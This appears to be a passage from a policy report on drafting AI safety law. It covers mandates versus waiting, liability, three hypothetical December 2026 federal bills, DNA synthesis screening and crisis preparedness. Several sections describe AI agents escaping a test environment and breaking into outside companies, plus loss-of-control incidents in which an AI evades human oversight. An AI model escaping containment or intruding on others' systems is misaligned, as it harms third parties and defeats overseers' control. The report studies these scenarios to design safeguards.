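
The gain is large because most of the cost of a bad method falls in the seven years after everyone knows it is bad. Reviews don't always happen, though, and officials sometimes ignore the results. If r is the chance that the review takes place and removes a failed method, the value is

2.0 + 19.6 × r

The mandate is worth 2.0 + 19.6r, where r is the probability that the review happens, and waiting is worth 5.25. If the review has a 50% chance of happening, the mandate is worth 11.8. It beats waiting if r is above about 0.17.

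An expiry date works differently because it removes even a good method unless the legislature renews it. If the chance of renewal is the same 0.25, the first three years are worth 0.6 and renewal adds 5.25, for a total of 5.85.

| Course of action | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Fixed mandate | 2.0 |
| Wait three years for proof | 5.25 |
| Mandate that expires after three years, with a 0.25 chance of renewal | 5.85 |
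| Mandate with a review that happens half the time | 11.8 |
| Mandate with a review that always happens | 21.6 |

So if the legislature has lost interest, an expiry date is barely better than waiting, while even a half-reliable review is worth about twice as much. This calculation puts Coffee's side of the argument into numbers. Expiry would be worth more than the half-reliable review only if the chance of renewing a good measure rose above about 53 percent.

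The advantage of acting early shrinks fast when the method is a long shot or when failure is expensive:

| Assumption changed | Fixed mandate | Waiting | Certain review | Review chance needed to beat waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 5.25 | 21.6 | 17% |
| Method has a 0.2 chance of working | −12.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 69% |
| A failed method costs 10 a year | −40.0 | 5.25 | 9.0 | 92% |

If the chance of success falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the early mandate is justified only if the review is more likely than not to work. People who trust a failed safeguard drop other precautions, so false assurance could easily raise the harm from failure to 10. An early mandate is therefore a poor choice for a method that probably doesn't work and that people would rely on heavily, and a compulsory alignment pass fits that description fairly well. It is a good choice for a modest duty that would do little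 harm if it proved useless.

The example assumes that three years settle the question, although evidence about AI safety methods is often ambiguous. It also assumes that a review never removes a method that works, although an industry that dislikes a rule will try to get it removed. But the example also omits a benefit of a mandate, which may produce the proof faster than waiting would, because a method that every large developer uses generates far more data than one that a few researchers study.

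### Writing a law that officials can correct

The easiest way to guard against acting too early is to require a result or a disclosure and leave the method open. A statute can require developers to keep agents under test away from other people's systems, and inspectors can see whether an agent got out. Congress did something similar for train control, though it still set the deadline too early. For many AI risks, however, nobody can measure the result. In a 2003 article on other industries, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued that it can make sense to require each company to plan for its risks and follow its plan when regulators can't measure outcomes well and companies differ a great deal. California's safety-framework duty takes this approach, which suits a young field but is only as demanding as the plans companies write.

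Legislators can also leave the standards to an agency, which can hire people who understand the tests and revise a test within months, while a legislature may need years. But Congress has to give the agency that power clearly. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so a developer would have a good chance of defeating a safety standard that rested on a vague phrase. Congress also has to create and fund the office. The LessWrong critique of the July FRONTIER Act objected that the bill barely created the body that would carry it out. Delegation can also postpone a decision for years, as it did with the reporting duty that the 2022 cyber-incident law left undefined.

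The statute also needs to specify what happens when the agency falls behind. Under OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release, but it could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan observes that the requirement would therefore bind companies only as far as CAISI could keep up. Under a licensing law, a model stays unreleased until someone approves it, so an understaffed agency would hold back safe models, whereas under OpenAI's proposal it would let unchecked ones out. A compromise would allow release in stages, to a limited group of users, until the agency finished its evaluation.

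An equivalence clause lets a company use a method other than the required one if it shows that the result is at least as safe. US aviation regulators allow this when an aircraft doesn't meet a particular rule but other features make up for it. In AI, such a clause would let a developer replace an outdated monitoring technique without waiting for the government to approve a new rule. But showing equivalence requires an agreed measure of safety. The clause would work for detecting escapes, where both methods can be tested in the same drill, and would mean little for alignment training, which has no such measure.

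Expiry dates have a mixed history. The 1994 federal ban on certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" had a ten-year limit, and Congress let it lapse in 2004. Several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were due to end in 2005, but Congress repeatedly renewed them, and the last few lapsed only in 2020. In both cases, organized interests probably influenced the outcome more than any assessment of how well the measure worked. A safer option is a review clause under which an independent body reports by a fixed date and the agency must change or drop the requirement unless it publicly explains why the findings don't justify doing so. Basic duties, such as reporting, would have no expiry date. Legislators could reserve expiry dates for emergency powers, where the main danger is that officials keep using them after the emergency.

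Staging the duties lets a legislature act soon after a disaster, even if some measures aren't ready. A single act can require disclosure at once, start an audit requirement when auditors exist, and instruct an agency to set technical standards later. The later stages are already law, so they don't depend on the public staying angry. A company can still lobby to postpone them, as happened to the EU's duties on high-risk systems, but the schedule stands unless the company persuades a legislature to change it.

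### Liability as a rule without a method

A legislature can avoid choosing safeguards by making developers pay for the harm their models do. Developers then have a reason to find the cheapest methods that work, including ones no official has heard of, and to change them as the technology changes. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, takes this approach. Khan treats liability for severe harm as the backstop for OpenAI's proposed framework, and as the hardest part of it to settle. The liability Khan describes has no blanket "safe harbour" to excuse companies that followed the official rules.

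Ordinary negligence law already allows some claims, but the victim of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would normally have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. That is hard to prove when nobody agrees on what reasonable care is for a new kind of test and most of the evidence is on the developer's servers. A statute that held developers responsible for what their agents do to outsiders would make such claims easier to win.

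Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent damage larger than it could pay for. If a company could pay at most $100 billion and its model caused $1 trillion in damage, it would bear only a tenth of the loss. Nuclear power raised the same issue. In 1957 Congress combined compulsory private insurance with a government indemnity and a cap on what operators could owe, and in 1975 it added a pool that reactor operators must pay into after a serious accident. Lawsuits also can't compensate people who were killed, and a suit filed after an AI disaster might take years to settle who was responsible, by which time the model would be long obsolete.

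So liability fits best where harms are large enough to matter to the company, small enough for it to pay, and traceable to one model. The July break-in meets all three conditions, but a biological attack carried out with a model's help might meet none. Liability also combines well with the other drafting choices, as long as a company that follows a required method can still be held liable if it had reason to know the method was failing. If following the method were a complete defense, the method would become fixed again, because no company would spend money on doing better than the law required.

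### The three federal bills of December 2026

By the first week of December, members of Congress had published three serious proposals for regulating frontier models. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

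According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
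| Binding federal safety standard | Yes, set by the government | Approval required before release | No |
| Power to stop a model | Commerce Secretary can block a release | Regulator can refuse approval | Government can block dangerous models |
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |

FRONTIER leaves the most open. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the July version for avoiding "baking detailed technical standards into law" and instead licensing private verifiers to judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, likewise said in a statement on Capitol Releases that freezing perfect rules in place "won't work".

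The approach avoids fixing a rule in place, but it relies on adequacy audits that are not ready yet, and developers could favour the verifiers who approve most easily. The July version included a sensible partial check on the verifiers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a yearly Government Accountability Office report on whether they remained independent of the AI industry. The July version also set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

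MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect put the Trump administration's present informal arrangement into law. One improvement is that developers would know that they needed permission and which office to ask. But no general standard for granting permission is ready, so in its first years the regulator would decide largely on judgement. A good licensing law would make it publish its reasons and let the company appeal. The sponsor had earlier suggested a lighter duty as well. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called for independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks.

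SAFE combines more of the drafting choices than the other two. Models would have to meet government standards, and evaluators would test them before both internal and external deployment, so the rules would cover a prototype like the one behind the July break-in. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws and said it was "built to adapt" as the technology changes.

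SAFE would also let CAISI require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a specified level of human oversight of their work. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, and call the bill the first to deal directly with the pace of development. Delegation would let CAISI change the limit as AI changed, which a statute could not do. But to enforce a limit on growth, CAISI would need a measure of growth that holds up in court, which METR's time horizons do not yet provide. The draft would also allow rules that are easier to check, such as a limit on inputs like computing power or a requirement that named people approve certain experiments.

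Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable SAFE's main defect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028, eight months after Illinois's first audit requirement. Some delay is justified, since hiring and training government evaluators would take most of a year. But for a year and a half the Secretary could halt a model without the tests, standards and resident evaluators that would help show when halting it made sense. The June export order went wrong in much the same way.

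Congress could fix this by setting a separate date for each duty. The largest developers already publish safety frameworks and report incidents under California law, so a federal version of those duties could begin within weeks. The first evaluators could start with the few companies that have the most capable models while the agency hired the rest. A halting order issued before the standards were ready could expire after, say, 14 days unless the Secretary published the evidence for it. The liability rule could apply from the day the President signed the bill, because it requires no action by the agency, which would not exist yet.

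## Choosing measures for three kinds of incident

Legislators who give each duty its own start date still have to decide which duties come first, and that depends on what went wrong. A containment rule would do a lot about an escaped agent but nothing about a forged video. The three incidents below are hypothetical and happen in early 2027, under laws that were in force or already signed in December 2026. In the first 30 days, a government is mostly limited to powers it already holds and text already drafted. Within six months it can pass a short statute or issue an urgent agency rule, and within two years it can hire inspectors.

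### An agent that stops payments for a week

A developer is testing an unreleased model. Agents running on the model get out of the test environment, break into a company that processes card payments for thousands of shops, and corrupt its records. Payments stop for a week. Nobody dies, but the losses pass $1 billion.

The developer would probably halt the test on its own once it knew. Officials would need to save the evidence and find out whether other developers' agents could do the same. The reporting laws would help more than they did in July, because a loss of this size probably crosses the catastrophic threshold in California's SB 53, though the developer's lawyers might dispute whether lost sales count as property damage. The European Code of Practice requires faster reporting, giving signatories two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days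 for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to Zhang and colleagues.

In the first 30 days, Congress could pass a short emergency act requiring every large developer to keep its agents' logs, cut internal tests off from the open internet, and report any escape from the past year. That would be fast even after a disaster, since the train-control mandate took 34 days and built on years of earlier work. Meanwhile, federal agencies could put the same conditions in their contracts for AI services, which should not require a new statute.

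Within six months, a reporting rule with observable triggers could be in force, and inspectors could be running escape drills at the largest companies. The payment company may say little about how the agents got in if it fears its own regulators, so it needs a different measure. In November, the White House task force asked agencies for leniency toward companies that report voluntarily and in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Congress could make that leniency binding for victims. Giving the developer the same leniency would remove much of its reason to contain its tests.

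Within two years the government could add resident evaluators, an investigation board with its own staff, and yearly audits of whether monitoring covers every internal test. A law creating liability for harm to outsiders could take effect as soon as the President signed it, but it would normally not cover the payment company's losses, which came earlier.

Government approval before public release, a popular measure, would not have helped here because the company never tried to release the model. Approval before internal use might have helped, but only if the evaluators had examined the test environment as well as the model.

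### A biological attack planned with a model's help

A small group plans a biological attack with advice from a commercial AI model, and more than 50 people die. Police find that the model answered questions it should have refused.

A kill switch, which many people would call for, would not have prevented the attack, because the group had its answers weeks before anyone knew there was a reason to switch the model off. A shutdown afterwards might stop a copycat, but it would also take the model away from the hospitals and laboratories dealing with the outbreak.

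Within the 30 days, the developer could take narrower steps, such as saving the attackers' account records, blocking more requests about dangerous biology, and giving verified laboratories a version with fewer blocks. Anthropic trained a new classifier for hacking requests in under three weeks in June, so the timetable is realistic. The model would refuse some vaccine researchers' requests until somebody had checked who they were.

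All of this depends on the attackers using a model that a company hosts. A safeguard outside the AI system works whichever model they use, or if they use none. Attackers with a plan still need the organism, and one way to get it is to have its genetic material made to order.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely buy synthetic DNA and RNA, known together as nucleic acids, from companies that build any sequence a customer sends them. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe this as the main chokepoint for stopping misuse, since it is where a digital sequence turns into physical material. Screening an order usually involves four steps:

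1. Software compares the sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. If it finds a close match, a trained person checks whether the match matters. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so false alarms are common.
3. The company checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material.
4. The company fills the order, refuses it, or reports it to the authorities.

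*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to companies that began screening voluntarily more than 20 years ago. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian embarrassed the industry by using an invented company name to buy a short fragment of smallpox DNA. The human review in step 2 was expensive from the start, and the price of DNA kept falling. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed replacing the review with an automatic check against a fixed list, which was cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected, and the two companies dropped the idea within months.

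Screening is becoming compulsory in the United States in two parts. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy that replaced a framework from 2024. People who receive federal money for life-science research will have to buy only from approved suppliers, according to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the screening standards and test the tools. The Department of Health and Human Services will keep a public list of qualifying suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

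The other piece is California's AB 1864, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026 (enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864*, 2026). It applies to anyone who makes synthetic DNA, or the benchtop machines that print it, in California or for customers there, regardless of who pays. One sentence in the law makes the voluntary 2024 framework mandatory by requiring companies to comply wherever the framework uses the word "should". That framework began with sequences of 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). Suppliers must also keep records for at least three years, according to a Rutgers University summary.

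| | Federal policy, November 2026 | California AB 1864 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Buyers with federal life-science funding | All suppliers and machine makers selling in the state |
| Shortest sequence screened | 50 nucleotides | 200, then 50 from October 13, 2027 |
| Who checks | NIST tests screening tools and suppliers | Suppliers declare compliance publicly; the Attorney General can sue |
| Records kept | Eight years | Three years |
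| Penalty | Loss of funding, and up to five years without new federal money | Up to $5,000 a day |
| Full force | October 2027 | October 2027 |

California's law probably takes effect on January 1, 2027, as most Californian laws do. The maximum fine is about $1.8 million a year, which would affect a small supplier more than a large one. Only the September 2024 text counts until the legislature amends the law, but the White House replaced that text 36 days after Newsom signed. Suppliers in California must therefore follow an outdated federal text, although a supplier that meets the stricter new federal rules would probably satisfy most of the old ones too.

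The biggest gap is that, outside California, a privately funded buyer can use a supplier that doesn't screen. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Experts quoted in the journal Science, as reported by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, say that the federal policy covers newly sold benchtop machines but not those already in laboratories, that it doesn't apply outside the United States, and that NIST may not get the money for its new work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins also notes that people can alter or obtain pathogens without ordering DNA, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

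Screening would miss some orders even if many more companies did it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of the organization Sentinel Bio. It wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent screened and nine in ten of those caught a test order, 28 percent of all suppliers would still miss it. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers those are.

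Within 30 days of an attack, Congress could extend screening to every buyer by doing nationally what California did in AB 1864, which runs to only 1,167 words with its official summary. The idea also has political support, since the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of DNA manufacturers signed a June letter asking for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that another industry pays for, so the manufacturers' signatures carry more weight. But some manufacturers already pay for screening and would like their competitors to pay too.

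Copying the old framework first is safer than asking an agency to write a better one quickly. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to replace it, but by NTI's count the new policy came 15 months after that deadline. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could be the next stage. NTI wants lawmakers to merge them, cover all suppliers, and have the Commerce Department write binding rules within a year. An emergency act could shorten that to six months for customer checks, reporting and record-keeping, which big suppliers already do. It could also let suppliers warn each other about suspicious customers without fear of being sued, as *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* proposes.

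Tests of whether the screening works belong in the two-year stage. Mehta and Hopkins warn that without validated ways to measure what a tool can detect, a mandate may add paperwork but little security. AI-designed sequences are hard to screen because they may not resemble anything on a list. Two years might also be enough to deal with the older benchtop machines, for instance by paying laboratories to trade them in. By then, the law could also require a developer whose model had demonstrated a dangerous biological ability to limit that ability to verified users.

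Screening rules in other countries would still matter. The European Commission has proposed compulsory screening with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. Britain has only voluntary guidance, and China has no national policy, although some of its largest suppliers follow an industry protocol. American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of the market, so foreign companies that want their business would have to screen.

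### A bank run started by forged videos

Hundreds of accounts post videos in which the head of a regional bank tells staff that the bank cannot pay its depositors. Other videos show a regulator apparently confirming it. The forgers used a video generator that they downloaded and ran on their own machines, so the files carry no marks identifying them as AI-generated. Customers start moving their money by phone.

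A bank facing a run over forged videos would have only hours to respond. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, frightened by real losses, tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Regulators closed the bank the next morning, and two days later the government guaranteed all its deposits under an exception that Congress added to banking law in 1991. A similar guarantee would do more than any AI rule to stop a run over forged videos. It might also be easier to justify, because the bank in the forged-video scenario is sound.

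Legislators would probably turn first to requiring companies to watermark AI video, since the wording already exists. That would not have helped here, because the forgers ran the generator themselves. The three state laws on frontier developers would not apply either, however large the losses, because the forgers' model did not help with a weapon, launch a cyberattack or escape anyone's control.

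Rules about genuine videos would be more useful in the first 30 days. Bank regulators could tell banks to sign their official statements cryptographically and publish them at an address that customers already know. Large platforms could agree to keep a contact on duty for regulators, show signed statements beside the disputed videos, and save the forgers' posts and account records for investigators. A law ordering platforms to delete the videos would be slower and riskier, because American courts have blocked laws on election deepfakes and a mistaken order could remove a true warning about a failing bank.

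After six months, regulators could require banks to rehearse their response to a false rumour as part of their plans for sudden withdrawals, and a law could forbid platforms to remove signatures from official videos. The two-year package could include a duty to label suspected fakes as suspected, with a fast appeal. Detectors may have improved by then, but an error rate that is tolerable for holiday pictures could be disastrous if a central banker's real announcement were labelled as a suspected fake.

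### What has to exist before the event

Each of the 30-day packages relies on preparation that governments have mostly not done. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines incidents in which an AI system escapes effective human oversight. It found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. OpenAI's response to its June alert showed that the lack of a threshold matters in practice. The report cautions that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and recommends shared definitions, written procedures for raising the alarm, and regular exercises.

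Zhang and colleagues compare developers' safety frameworks with China's emergency law, which divides the work into preparing for a crisis, watching for signs of one, responding to it and rebuilding afterwards. The frameworks cover only the first two phases. China's national emergency plan has listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases since February 2025, and the country's guidelines for generative AI sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Officials elsewhere could borrow the severity levels to decide when a company's problem becomes the government's responsibility.

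In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues use a more ambitious method. They identify what a government must be able to do, such as cutting off a model's computing power, and consider how many different crises would require each ability. They listed 65 abilities and rated 13 of them, finding only one that a government could improvise in time. In some loss-of-control scenarios the response would fail without 12 of the 13, so having half might be little better than having none. Biological and cyber crises looked easier, because existing agencies could handle parts of them.

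These ratings are rough. Mengesha and colleagues assigned them themselves, with at most two raters for each ability, and call the numbers illustrative. But the main contrast in the ratings is plausible. Coordination between institutions helped in more scenarios than almost anything else, yet it was decisive in only 4 percent of them, while containing a deployed model was decisive in 32 percent. Coordination also costs little, and Mengesha and colleagues advise governments to name a lead institution for each type of crisis now.

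| Needed beforehand | Agent intrusion | Biological attack | Bank run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft text | Containment, logging and reporting duties | AB 1864 and the two federal bills | Rules for signed official statements |
| Lead agency | CISA, once Congress gives it the power | Health department for the outbreak, Commerce for suppliers | Treasury and the bank regulators |
| Pilot | Escape drills at two or three developers | NIST tests of screening tools | Signed videos from a few banks |
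| Secure channel | Developers, CISA and likely victims | DNA suppliers, AI developers and the FBI | Banks, regulators and platforms |
| Trained staff | Engineers who can read agents' logs | Biologists who can judge flagged orders | Officials who can verify a video within minutes |

The planning would take relatively little work. Mengesha and colleagues' full exercise rates 65 abilities against 28 scenarios, or 1,820 pairs. With three raters per pair, experts would make 5,460 judgements. At ten minutes each, these would take 910 hours, or about 23 weeks of work for one person. Even at an hour each, they would take roughly three person-years. Building the missing abilities would take far more work, and the staffing is easy to underestimate. A desk staffed day and night needs 168 hours of cover a week, which means at least five people after holidays and training. Separate desks for the three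 incidents would therefore need at least 15 people, not counting company inspectors.

Exercises show whether the arrangements work. For the bank run, officials could post a harmless test video to a private channel and time how long the bank takes to publish a signed denial and how long platforms take to display it. Britain already tests its general emergency abilities this way to some extent. Its 2026 national assessment covered 23 of them and, for the first time, had a separate team look for weaknesses. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, no British body is responsible for working out what AI crises would require across departments.

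A short list of rehearsed incidents can also mislead. Britain ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, but its plans for one did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Of the 15 scenarios that the United States once used for national planning, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities that planners drew from them. Planners should therefore change one important fact each time they rehearse. If the biological attackers had used a downloaded model, for example, officials could not close an account or give orders to a company, and would have to rely on DNA suppliers, doctors and the police.
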